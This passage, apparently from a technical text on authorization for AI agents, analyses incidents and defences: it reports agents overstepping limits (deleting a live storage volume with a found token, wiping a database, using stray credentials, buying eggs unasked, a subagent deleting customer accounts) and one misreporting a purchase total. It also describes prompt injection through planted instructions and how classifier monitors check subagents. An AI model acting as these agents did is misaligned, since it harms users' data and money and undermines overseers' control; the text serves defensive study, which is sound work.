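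One way to test the competing explanations is to change only one factor. If the PocketOS token could only have edited domains, Railway would have refused the request and the data would have survived. But the agent would still have tried to delete storage on a guess, and it might have looked for another token. Missing access does not always stop an agent. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) gives the example of the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

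If the token had kept its full powers but the agent had stopped at the mismatch and asked for help, the data would again have survived. But the token would have stayed in its file, where the next agent or anyone who stole the laptop could have used it.

With better backups or a delay on deletions, the agent would still have deleted the live volume, but PocketOS could have restored it quickly. Railway did have a copy, so the usual complaint about missing backups is slightly inaccurate, but PocketOS had no copy that it could find and restore by itself. That made the outage much longer but did not cause the deletion.

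The deletion required both the broad token and the agent's choice, and showing that one was necessary does not excuse the other. Amazon's defence is that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. That is true, and it shows that the role was too broad, but it does not show that a competent engineer would have chosen to delete it.

Narrowing the token's permissions is the more reliable remedy because it works whatever the agent chooses, but it is possible only when the task does not need the dangerous permission. Antjanlaban's repair required deleting a volume, so the token needed permission to delete volumes, and safety would still have depended on the agent choosing the right one.

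The July 2026 case also shows that "the agent's choice" can mean choosing to delete data or choosing a command without recognizing that it deletes data. The PocketOS agent explicitly requested a deletion, so checking with the user before deleting anything would probably have prevented it. The agent using Prisma apparently mistook the command for a comparison, so it could have followed a rule about deletions and still wiped the database. A command classifier that judged the command by its name might also have let it through. Madden's explanation fits the Prisma case much better than it fits PocketOS. If Prisma had refused to use a scratch database that already contained data, the agent's mistake would have produced only an error message.

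### The second credential in the checkout session

At step 4 of the checkout session, the agent runs the migration with the staging credential the developer supplied. Its access roughly matches its authority here, provided the repair needs the staging copy at all. The July 2026 case suggests confirming the address before running the command.

Step 5 closely resembles the PocketOS case, in which the agent also treated a credential it found as one it could use. The checkout agent is easier to excuse, because its credential is for a database and belongs to the project it is repairing, whereas the PocketOS agent took a token for web domains from an unrelated file. Finding the credential did not give either agent authority to use it.

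The same test can show what would have prevented step 6. If the second credential had opened only a staging database, the migration could not have reached customers. If the agent had asked about the failed login, the developer could have sent a new staging password, though the live password would still have been in the file. A backup would have helped less than at PocketOS, because the migration adds a column, which is usually easy to remove. The more immediate danger is that the change disrupts a checkout customers are using.

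The team and the agent would therefore share responsibility, but step 5 is a better place to intervene than step 6. A rule against using any credential except the one supplied would stop an agent that mistakes the live database for staging, while an instruction to leave the live database alone would not. Task-scoped credentials could enforce much the same limit from outside the model, but only if the live password were no longer in a file the agent could read.

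## From giving information to making purchases and changing accounts

A wrong answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it. In early 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to look for a cheaper internet plan. It reported one for $13 a month because it had missed the minus sign in "-$13", which the provider's page listed as the difference from the $68 he was paying. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) recounts that Fowler checked the page, asked for the full price and got the right one, so the mistake cost him nothing. But when he asked the same agent about eggs, it made a $31.43 purchase, which he discovered through his credit card app.

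When an agent makes a payment, signs an agreement or edits an account, the action takes effect before anyone can review it, unless the harness or the outside service pauses first. A subscription can commit an employer to months of payments, and a changed email address can give someone else control of an account. Placing an order also involves choices that an answer can leave open. Someone who asks where eggs are cheapest has not chosen a shop, a delivery speed or a tip, so an agent that places the order chooses these itself.

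### Requests for information in the incident record

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of breakdown between agents and people. The most common kind, with 261 incidents, is "boundary violation", in which an agent reaches further or does more than users understood they had delegated. One form of it is an agent turning a request for information into an action with consequences, as with Fowler's eggs.

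The taxonomy doesn't count this form separately, and the 261 incidents include much else. In 170 of them, the user was involved in each contribution the agent made, as when a student asked an image tool for a more professional portrait and it lightened her skin. Agents took the lead in only 91. The databases also depend on what people report, so these counts can't show how often agents buy things without permission. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that the search missed around 230 incidents in all. None of the 23 needed a new category.

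All 12 kinds of breakdown occurred both when users were closely involved and when agents led the work, but the consequences differed. If an agent adds more than the user asked for to a picture or a paragraph, the user can reject it, but an agent that works alone for ten minutes can overstep in the same way in a shop or another person's account. Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on how much it completes before a person is next involved.

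### The Operator purchase

Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He also logged in to grocery delivery services so that Operator could search them. It did not occur to him at the time that logging in also let the agent pay with the credit cards saved in those accounts.

Operator first found cartons for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs there to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later he got a notification on his phone that he had made a purchase. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 7 February 2025. The eggs cost $13.19, and the rest of the bill was $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag. Operator afterwards reported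 the total as $19.68.

Fowler's request covered some of the steps that led to the order. Shops often show their fees only at checkout, so an agent comparing delivered prices may have to fill a cart, and Fowler had explicitly allowed that on the first site. But the comparison was complete once the total appeared. Placing the order added nothing to the answer, which makes it redundant by the purpose test of Tschantz and colleagues. It was also task drift, because it moved the work from product research to purchasing without a new request.

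Fowler's request may have implied an order, since Fowler supplied an address and logins, and people who ask about eggs for delivery often want to buy them. A human assistant might have guessed the same. But the request didn't specify which order to place. "Cheapest" could mean the lowest price per dozen or the smallest bill, and four of the $5.99 cartons would have met Mercato's minimum and cost $23.96 before fees. Someone looking for the cheapest eggs also probably wouldn't want to pay for priority.

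Many people would let an agent search for products but not pay for them, as Operator did. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products and 37% would let it authorize payments, so at least 19% would allow the first but not the second.

### Confirmation before payment

OpenAI's launch announcement, which Futurism quotes, said that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI told The Washington Post that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

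That last promise suggests that the safeguard depended at least partly on the model recognizing when to use it. Operator did pause reliably when it needed a password, handing the browser over so that Fowler could type it in himself. A saved card removes any similar pause at checkout, because the agent doesn't need the user to enter anything.

OpenAI kept this rule in a later product, ChatGPT's agent mode. According to AARP, an American organization for older people, the agent asks for permission before actions such as making a purchase, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. Like the rule for Operator, this describes intended behavior, so it is weak evidence that the agent always asks. The taxonomy lists other ways approval can fail: the step may be missing for the one operation that matters, the agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, or people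 may stop reading what they approve.

An agent can ask for confirmation as designed and still mislead the user. Suppose Operator had asked Fowler whether to buy the eggs for $19.68, the total it later reported. He might have agreed, and Instacart would still have charged him $31.43. The approval would cover the actual charge only if the figures came from the merchant.

### What a signed mandate fixes

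Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) was designed with this in mind. It uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorized. The first version had one kind of mandate for when the user is present at the purchase and another for when the user is not.

A cart mandate is used when the user is present. The merchant draws up the cart and signs it as a promise to fulfill the order. The user then signs it, typically with a key stored on their device. The cart mandate fixes the exact goods, the total and its currency, the delivery address, the parties, a single payment method and any refund conditions, so with one Fowler would have seen the $31.43 total before paying.

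An intent mandate is for purchases made while the user is away. The agent drafts it and the user signs it. It can specify the merchant, the acceptable payment methods, the products or categories, and criteria such as whether the purchase must be refundable. It also has an expiry time. The agent restates the request in the mandate so that the user can catch a misunderstanding. An intent mandate is close to a grant because it records an operation, its objects and a period.

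However, it sets limits and lets others choose within them. In AP2's example, a user wants two concert tickets as near the stage as possible for at most $1,000. The merchant finds three seating options that qualify. It can ask the user to come back and pick one, or sell the cheapest seats that meet the criteria. So a merchant that benefits from completing the sale may decide whether the user's instructions were clear enough.

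Google released a second version when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on replacing passwords. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the cart and intent mandates with a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. The first version also had a payment mandate, but it was mainly used to tell the card network and the bank that an agent was involved. Each new mandate can be closed, which means it describes one specific transaction, or open, which means it sets limits. A user who is present signs the closed mandates. If the user will be away, they sign open mandates, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key.

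The merchant must then check the purchase against every limit in the open checkout mandate, and the provider of the payment credentials does the same for the payment. Both checks and the screen on which the user signs must run in ordinary code, without a language model. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits on payment, including permitted merchants, payment instruments, an amount range, and a total budget for repeated purchases.

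Mandates are better for settling disputes than for conveying what a user wants. If the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user signs the cart anyway, the record shows that the user approved blue shoes. It also shows when a purchase falls outside a signed intent. Each payment network still decides who bears the loss. The second version also doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants, so an agent that mistook Fowler's question for an order would have drafted a mandate to buy eggs. But Fowler would have had to sign it, and he would probably have noticed the mistake before any money moved.

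The protection also works only if the merchant or payment provider asks for a mandate. Operator used an ordinary website, a customer's login and a saved card, so Instacart may have been unable to tell it from Fowler. An agent that shops this way can bypass the protocol unintentionally.

By late 2026 the payments industry was still working on a common standard. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would develop specifications from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, a related framework that Mastercard built with Google. In October, PYMNTS reported that merchants, banks and card networks did not routinely exchange information about what a consumer had authorized. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, was developing a service that would let them record and look up that information.

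### Accounts, identity and entitlement

A shopper who authorizes a purchase is usually spending their own money. In customer support, the agent acts for a company, but someone else makes the request. The agent has to establish who is asking, whether that person controls the account, and whether company policy entitles them to the change, because even a genuine customer can ask for a refund that the rules don't allow. Asking for confirmation doesn't establish any of these things, since an impostor would also confirm the change.

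Well-documented public cases of a support assistant changing an account for the wrong person are hard to find. In the closest example in the taxonomy, an agent testing what it could do in a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. The agent was not described as a support assistant and nobody had impersonated anyone, but the person who lost their place had no connection to the agent or its user.

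Researchers therefore study the problem mostly through simulated customers. A common test is tau2-bench. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate a method for keeping track of permissions, on 50 airline tasks (bookings, cancellations, cabin changes and baggage) and 114 retail tasks (orders, returns, exchanges and account updates). Each task has a database, a set of tools and a written company policy. One language model plays the customer from a private script, while the agent sees only the policy, the tools and the conversation.

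In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight if it is refundable, and says that an earlier representative approved this. The policy doesn't allow the cancellation because the ticket is an uninsured economy fare, the customer's plans have changed, and more than 24 hours have passed since the booking. An agent without extra safeguards misjudged the 24-hour window, told the customer that a full refund was available, and cancelled the reservation with the customer's approval. That approval was based on a false statement and could not override the policy.

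The benchmark's official score compares the final database with the expected one and, in some tasks, checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. An agent could therefore get full marks after changing the right order without proper permission. To catch this, Wang and colleagues had two separate instances of a language model check whether every database change followed the policy and was adequately authorized. A person resolved their disagreements.

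### The Authorization Closure Graph

Permissions often change during a support conversation. A customer who is booking flights for two passengers may move one of them to Saturday. If the agent keeps using the earlier permission, it may buy a ticket the customer no longer wants. If it discards every permission, it has to ask again about the passenger whose plans haven't changed. The Authorization Closure Graph (ACG) records what each permission depends on, so the system can discard only the permissions the change affects.

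The graph has three types of node. Authority nodes hold what the user has permitted, such as a maximum price. Evidence nodes hold facts from a trusted source, such as the airline's current quote. Derived nodes hold what follows from other nodes, such as the amount the user is about to pay. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first, and the arrows never form a loop.

For every node, the graph records separately whether its value is current and whether the user has authorized that value. A derived node is current only if it was calculated from the latest version of everything it depends on. It gets its authority in one of three ways:

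Inherit: auth(v) = avail(v) × Π auth(u)

Bounded: auth(v) = avail(v) × b(v) × Π auth(u)

Confirm: auth(v) = avail(v) × q(v)

Every term is 0 or 1. avail(v) is 1 if the value is current. Π auth(u) is the product of the authority terms for the nodes that v's permission comes from, excluding evidence nodes because permission cannot come from a fact. b(v) is 1 if the value is within the stated limit, and q(v) is 1 if the user has approved this version of the value.

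The inherit rule is for values that add no new consequence. For example, if a customer has approved a flight, the system can copy its number into a form without asking again. The bounded rule is for values the user has limited in advance. The confirm rule is for new consequences that need their own approval. Suppose a customer pays for a $348 fare with a $500 certificate that gives no change. The customer may have approved both the flight and the certificate without noticing that they will lose $152, so the system has to disclose the loss and ask.

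#### A $120 quote against a $100 cap

Suppose a customer allows up to $100 for a ticket and the airline quotes $80. The cap is an authority node, the quote is an evidence node, and the payment is a derived node under the bounded rule. The payment is current and below the cap, and the cap is in force, so the payment's authority is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

The airline then raises the quote to $120. The evidence node moves to a new version, and the payment node is no longer current because it still refers to the old one. The system recalculates the payment as $120, which makes it current again. But the payment now exceeds the cap, so its authority is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, and the agent may not make it even though the amount is correct.

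The system blocks any action that breaks a company rule, because a customer can't waive such a rule. But customers can raise their own price caps, so the system shows the customer the booking, the new quote and the $20 excess, and asks whether to raise the cap for this booking. If the customer agrees, the cap becomes $120 and the system is again authorized to make the payment. The approval covers only this purchase, and the system checks the facts once more just before it sends the order.

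#### Selective invalidation

If the $120 ticket is for the second of two passengers, the new cap applies only to that passenger. The same principle governs every revision. Let Δ be the set of nodes that an event changes directly, and let Reach(Δ) be all the nodes that depend on them, however indirectly. The system updates

I = Δ ∪ Reach(Δ)

and leaves the rest of the graph alone. When the customer moves the second passenger to Saturday, the old date loses its force, and so does the flight that depended on it. The first passenger's date, flight and price limit stay as they were. If both passengers share a flight, the customer can approve the bookings as a group, and a change to the shared flight then affects both.

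The system also avoids redundant questions by looking up one missing fact when it can derive several other values from that fact alone. Values under the bounded and confirm rules are exceptions because they need their own check or approval. Wang and colleagues prove that this method produces the smallest set of requests that covers everything missing at that moment, though not necessarily the shortest conversation.

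Only an authenticated reply from the user can create, change or withdraw authority, and only a trusted source can supply evidence. An instruction planted in a product page could still lead the model to propose a purchase, but it could not authorize the purchase.

### Results on airline and retail tasks

Wang and colleagues compared agents that had only the written policy with agents that also used the graph. They counted a task as a safe success if the agent achieved the right outcome without making any unsafe changes.

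| Tasks and model | Safe successes, policy only | Safe successes, with ACG | Tasks with an unsafe change, policy only | Tasks with an unsafe change, with ACG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 80.0% | 8 | 0 |
| Airline, GPT-5.6-Terra | 50.0% | 64.0% | 18 | 4 |
| Airline, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 50.0% | 72.0% | 23 | 2 |
| Retail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | 85.1% | 3 | 1 |
| Retail, GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% | 69.3% | 15 | 1 |
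| Retail, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 78.1% | 82.5% | 8 | 0 |

Across all six combinations, the number of tasks with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8 out of 492 (about 15% to under 2%). Overall task success rose or stayed level in five of the six, so the drop did not come simply from agents refusing to act. The exception was DeepSeek, which completed three fewer of the 114 retail tasks. Each agent attempted each task only once, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

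It is less clear which part of the method produced the improvement. One variant was identical except that it discarded all permissions after every relevant change. On the airline tasks, this variant made unsafe changes in 8, 6 and 7 tasks for the three models, compared with 0, 4 and 2 for the full method. This is odd, because discarding permissions should make the system ask more questions, not let more unauthorized changes through. The extra questions may have confused the model or the simulated customer, or the results may vary from run to run.

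A second experiment used no language models. Wang and colleagues took 13 recorded actions, built 936 cases in which permissions or facts changed in various ways, and applied each method's rules directly. The variant that discarded everything made no unsafe changes here, but when each method could have only four missing items supplied, it reached the right outcome in 37.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the full method. So the good evidence for selective invalidation is that it reduces the number of questions needed. Reusing old approvals without checking for changes led to unsafe actions in 702 of the 936 cases, but most of the cases contained a change by design, so this doesn't show how often old approvals go wrong in practice.

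### Rules that developers write

A developer has to define each tool's requirements in the graph: which facts to look up, which company rules apply, what consequences follow, and whether each consequence inherits its permission, has a limit or needs confirmation. To cancel a retail order, for example, the system must have the customer's verified identity and the order's owner, status and payment history. The order must belong to the customer and still be pending, and the reason must be one of the two the shop accepts. The customer must then approve the cancellation and the resulting refund.

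The model can't rewrite these rules during a conversation, but the system depends on the developer getting them right. Wang and colleagues prove that an approved action meets every requirement the developer specified, and they acknowledge that this doesn't cover consequences the developer overlooked. If cancelling an order also cancels a discount on another one and the developer didn't specify this, the system will approve the cancellation without mentioning the discount. The developer can also misunderstand the tool. A developer who thought the Prisma command in the July 2026 case only made a comparison would probably have classified it as harmless, and the graph would have allowed it.

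The rules can require a verified customer, but they also depend on another system to verify the customer's identity correctly. A thief who gets past the login can issue authenticated instructions, which the graph will treat as the customer's own.

Writing the rules is manageable for an airline or a shop, where a support agent may have a few dozen tools with narrow purposes. It is much harder for a coding agent with a terminal, because that single tool can run almost any command. A developer could write rules for the most dangerous commands and require confirmation for everything else, but the agent would then often stop to ask about harmless work.

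### Steps 7 and 8 of the checkout session

Comparing monitoring services at step 7 is within the request. As with the eggs, the agent could also go as far as a checkout page to find the full price.

The paid plan at step 8 is helpful at best, so the agent should have proposed it. Unlike the homeowners in *Dye v. Tamko*, the developer has not asked the agent to buy anything, so accepting a monitoring company's terms can't be incidental to a requested purchase.

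The developer may not have the authority to approve the purchase. The shop will owe the money, and it may let only managers start subscriptions. In that case, the developer's confirmation wouldn't help, just as a customer's confirmation wouldn't help with a refund that the policy rules out. Under ACG, the manager-only restriction would be a company rule, and the system would block the purchase.

If developers may buy such services, whether the purchase goes through depends on how the charge is authorized. Under the confirm rule, the agent would have to show the developer the plan and its price. Under the bounded rule, the charge would be unauthorized because the developer has set no limit. But if the rules let the charge inherit permission from the request for a comparison, the purchase would go through.

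Suppose the developer replies, "Go ahead, up to $50 a month." The agent picks a $40 plan, and the checkout page adds $20 for a second user. The $60 total exceeds the limit, so the system has to ask again. If the developer then decides not to buy anything, the permission to subscribe ends, but the permission to use the staging database for the repair remains. A monthly limit also doesn't restrict how long the subscription lasts, and a $40 plan costs $480 over a year. The developer would also need to set an end date or a total, which AP2's budget limit could record.

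None of this helps if the system can't recognize the purchase. In tau2-bench, the agent changes an order or reservation by calling a dedicated tool, so a rule can apply to that tool. In the checkout session, the agent uses a web browser, where buying a plan may take one more click like those it made while comparing prices. If the shop's card is saved in the browser, the monitoring company may not ask for anything else. The shop could remove the card and give the agent a separate purchasing tool that requires approval, while still letting it compare services as freely as before.

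## Subtasks handed to subagents

An agent that hands part of its work to a subagent has to pass on what the user wants and what the user has ruled out. In the checkout session, the parent agent wrote "tidy up test accounts", and the subagent deleted customer accounts. A parent agent can leave out a limit the user set or ask for something the user never requested, and the subagent may be unable to notice either.

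### What a subagent receives

In Claude Code, the parent starts a subagent with a tool call. According to Anthropic, the subagent works from a message in which the parent's model describes the subtask. Unless it is a fork (a copy of its parent), the subagent sees neither the earlier conversation nor the files the parent has read. It has its own standing instructions, and most kinds of subagent also load the project's instruction files. When the subagent finishes, it sends back a report, and its tool calls stay out of the parent's history. This saves space in the parent's context window, but the parent learns about the subagent's work only from the report.

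A subagent inherits most of its parent's tools. Claude Code removes a few, including the one for asking the user questions, so a subagent with a vague brief can't ask the developer to clarify it. An operator can remove more, but a code-review subagent without editing tools can still change files if it has a shell. Subagents also run on the same machine as their parent, so they can usually read the same configuration files and any passwords in them. By default, a subagent can start its own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation.

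A limit the user typed in the conversation reaches an ordinary subagent only if the parent copies it into the brief. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn that each handoff can compress, alter or lose such context. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user gave it permission only to read. The payment service then receives a valid credential, with nothing to show that the request came from a stranger's email.

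A brief can also be too narrow to show what the work is for. One subagent might list a shop's accounts with no recent orders while another writes a script that deletes every account on a list. Each job looks harmless, and neither subagent can see that together they will remove the shop's inactive customers. A fork of the parent would know more because it inherits the whole conversation, but it would also inherit any password the parent had read.

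### Needed by the task or requested by nobody

A subtask can belong to a different task class from the parent's work and still be within the user's request. The agent repairing the checkout test might ask a subagent to examine the structure of the staging database, which is database administration but necessary for the repair. A subtask is within the request if the user would expect it as part of the job, and the same standard applies to steps the parent takes itself. A parent that may not delete accounts also may not have another agent delete them.

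"Tidy up test accounts" fails this criterion, because no request mentions accounts and the checkout test can pass without it. But the subagent can't tell that the subtask was unrequested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the parent's instruction replaces the user's message inside the subagent, so every subtask looks authorized. The best place to catch an unrequested subtask is therefore the handoff, where it can still be compared with the user's words. Few of the complaints in the MANDATE study concerned improper delegation, but many users probably never read the briefs.

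### The narrowing rule

Narrowing, which security researchers call attenuation, means that an agent may pass on less authority than it has but never more. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a draft design for multi-agent systems, requires this and also requires that the chain of handoffs stay visible. Otherwise, a log could record every tool call without showing which handoff each call belonged to.

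Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, turn the rule into a check that ordinary code can run. Each agent holds a grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant and p is its purpose. L is the set of data labels it may handle, such as "confidential contract", O is the set of operations it may perform, and S is the set of destinations to which it may send data. The number d says how many further layers of handoff the grant allows, and r records whether someone has revoked it. A parent with grant Gₚ can create a child grant G꜀ only if all of these hold:

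purpose(G꜀) lies within purpose(Gₚ)

L꜀ ⊆ Lₚ, O꜀ ⊆ Oₚ, S꜀ ⊆ Sₚ

d꜀ < dₚ

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the child's set is also in the parent's. The parent's grant must also be active, with d above zero.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and the agent tries to delegate formatting the result to a subagent. The contract contains a malicious instruction to first send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The table compares a child grant that passes with one that includes the outside address. The handoff numbers are illustrative.

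| | Parent's grant | Accepted child | Refused child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | contract.summarize | contract.summarize/format | contract.summarize/format |
| Data | confidential contract | confidential contract | confidential contract |
| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit | transform, transmit |
| Destinations | reply to user, internal systems | reply to user | reply to user, outside web address |
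| Further handoffs | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The accepted child's purpose falls within its parent's. It has the same data, two of the parent's four operations, one of the parent's two destinations and a lower handoff number. The refused child differs only in the outside address, which isn't among the parent's destinations. DelegateGuard rejects that grant before the subagent starts, so it doesn't matter whether the subagent would have obeyed the clause.

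The rule also holds along a chain of any number of handoffs. If each subagent's permission set is contained in its parent's, the last agent can't hold a permission that was missing from the first grant. "Is a reasonable means to" doesn't carry along a chain in this way. Each subtask can be a reasonable means to the one before it without the last being a reasonable means to the original task, which is how a package delivery could lead to the sale of a spare wheel.

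DelegateGuard also checks each data-moving action against the acting agent's own grant. Revoking a grant cancels all grants below it, so a queued subagent can't start work after the user calls off the task.

### How well the rule worked in tests

Tran-Truong and colleagues planted malicious instructions in 45 office workflows. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of them, respectively, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. This mostly confirms that the code works as written, since each attack required something the grant did not allow.

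A second test is more informative because the agents exchanged messages over several turns and could try again after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and all 45 harmless workflows still finished. All nine remaining leaks were in code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. DelegateGuard checks what kind of data goes where but doesn't read the contents, so it can't distinguish a proper comment from one that reveals a secret.

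A fixed list of permitted destinations would have stopped many of the same leaks, but it allowed ten further cases that DelegateGuard blocked. In those cases, a subagent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

The defense depends on the first grant, which a trusted program creates from the user's request. The prototype uses templates for this. When the researchers added one outside address to that grant, as an operator might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. They succeeded because the first grant was too wide, even though every child grant was still properly narrower than its parent's.

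### Inherited permissions in coding agents

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported tests of three widely used coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They ran each agent five times in each of three permission modes. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write files outside its workspace if and only if its parent could.

These subagents had the same access as their parents, which the narrowing rule allows. A parent that needs wide access to install software would pass it on to a subagent that only has to count the lines in a file. DelegateGuard would also allow this, apart from the lower handoff number, because its conditions only set a maximum. For least privilege, someone must also decide what access each subtask needs. The finding covers only one kind of access, and five runs per combination could miss a rare exception.

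Permissions can also spread from a subagent to its parent. If the user approves a background subagent's permission request for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies the approval to the whole session. A developer who meant to help with one small subtask may therefore have expanded what every agent in the session can do.

### Checks at handoff and return

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The classifier also reviews subagents at the start and end of their work.

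Before a subagent starts, the classifier receives the user's messages and the parent's tool calls, including the brief. The classifier can block the handoff if the subtask goes beyond what the user authorized. When the subagent finishes, the classifier checks everything the subagent did, since a malicious page might have taken control of it partway through. If the classifier finds a problem at this point, Claude Code only adds a warning before the subagent's report, so that the parent reads the warning first.

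The difference is reasonable, since discarding a finished report over a false alarm could waste hours of good work. But a warning can't undo harm such as a deleted account. Between the two checks, preventing harm depends on the classifier's review of individual actions, and Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier monitoring a subagent may lack information about what the user originally wanted. If the first check wrongly approves a subtask, later checks may treat it as a genuine request. The published error rates don't separate handoffs from other actions, so it is unclear how often this happens.

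Claude Code also scans every report for text that imitates its own system messages and alters that text so the parent won't mistake it for a real system message. A header for the parent states that any instructions or claims of approval in the report "carry no authority from you", where "you" is the user. If a subagent writes that the user has approved a deletion, the parent should not treat this as approval. The parent's model could ignore the header, but any tool call that follows still has to pass the session's permission checks.

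### The case for strict narrowing

Suppose a coding agent isn't allowed to delete accounts but can start an account specialist that is. The coding agent can then get around its own limit by writing a brief that tells the specialist to delete them. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a version of the confused deputy problem, in which someone with less authority tricks a program with more authority into using it on their behalf. Strict narrowing prevents this because the specialist, when working for the coding agent, can do only what the coding agent could do itself.

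The main objection is that specialist subagents often need authority their parent agents should not have. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes tests for a new feature and then asks another agent to submit the code to a repository. The first agent needs permission to read design documents, the second needs repository permissions, and different systems control these permissions. A company might sensibly prevent the agent that writes code from submitting it.

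Under strict narrowing, the first agent would need repository rights just to pass them on. A parent that coordinates ten specialists would need the rights of all ten, which would make it the most dangerous agent in the system. The rule would then undermine least privilege, which it was adopted to enforce.

A grant could list the powers an agent may use separately from those it may only pass on, though DelegateGuard doesn't do this. Separate lists would prevent some accidents, such as a parent running the wrong command itself. But they would do little against a parent that has misunderstood the request or followed a planted instruction, because the parent would still write the specialist's brief.

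### Fresh grants and their cost

A specialist that needs more authority than its parent should get it directly from someone entitled to grant it, not from the parent. Ibrahim and Li require every agent's access to trace back to a user who is allowed to use the resource. In their example, Bob can view a folder and authorizes an agent to act for him for one hour, after which the agent loses access. Similarly, a person with repository rights could authorize the agent that submits the code, while the agent that wrote it has no such grant. For riskier work, their design can require approval from several people.

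The new grant has to be limited to the particular job. A specialist subagent with a permanent right to delete accounts would still be a confused deputy, because it would delete them for any parent agent that asked. A grant to delete a named list of accounts before six this evening would leave the parent far less to misuse.

Claude Code offers a looser form of this. A subagent's definition file can connect it to tool servers that its parent lacks. If the file belongs to a project, Claude Code connects to servers defined in it only after the user has said they trust the project's folder. A person gives that approval, but it covers every such server in the folder's agent files and isn't tied to a particular task. A developer who trusts a folder in order to start work may not realize that a subagent has gained a new tool.

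Asking for each grant separately would be more precise, but it would take time and people may stop paying attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had 1,053 paid testers work on code and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous命令. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated alternative. Still, the drop during a session suggests that frequent requests for grants would soon get little scrutiny.

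Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. They may reject a plan over taste as well as safety, so the comparison with approvals of individual commands is rough, but people seem to read a request more closely when it describes a whole piece of work. A harness might therefore work better if it asked for approval once, when the parent agent proposes the specialist, instead of at each of the specialist's commands.

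The person approving a grant also has to notice if it is too broad. In an incident inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier caught the mismatch, but a hurried manager who saw only a request for "billing access" might have missed it.

### Deciding whether a purpose is narrower

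Code can easily compare two lists of operations, but comparing purposes is harder. DelegateGuard writes purposes like folder paths, so "contract.summarize/format" falls within "contract.summarize" because it starts with the same text, followed by a slash. This compares only the spelling, so "contract.summarize/find-new-clients" would also pass. When Tran-Truong and colleagues tried to abuse purposes this way, the purpose check added little protection, but DelegateGuard's lists still blocked the attacks because a misleading name gave the subagent no new data or destinations.

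Ibrahim and Li point out that narrowing requires an ordering of scopes, which depends on the field. Files have an obvious ordering because a document sits in a folder and the folder sits in a workspace. Most purposes written in ordinary language have no such ordering. For example, "fix the failing checkout test" and "tidy up test accounts" both concern testing, but neither includes the other.

A subtask is usually a part of the task and seldom a narrower kind of it, so it can sound smaller than the task but need permissions that the other parts don't. Summarizing the confidential clauses is a narrower kind of summarizing the contract, and it needs no extra permissions. Running a migration is part of fixing the test, but it needs a permission that reading logs and editing code do not.

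An operator could list in advance what each purpose allows, for example by deciding that debugging includes reading logs and changing staging tables but not deleting accounts. This works for routine jobs, but the lists will sometimes be wrong for an unusual one. Alternatively, a model can judge whether the brief fits the request, as Claude Code's classifier does. A model can handle unfamiliar wording, but it can also make mistakes or be misled. Surapani and colleagues consider it unsettled how to describe a task precisely enough for machines and clearly enough for users.

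It makes sense to use both methods because they have different weaknesses. Code can enforce the lists whatever the brief says, and a model can check for subtasks that the lists allow but the user did not request. If the model makes a mistake, the lists still limit the damage.

### Steps 9 and 10 of the checkout session

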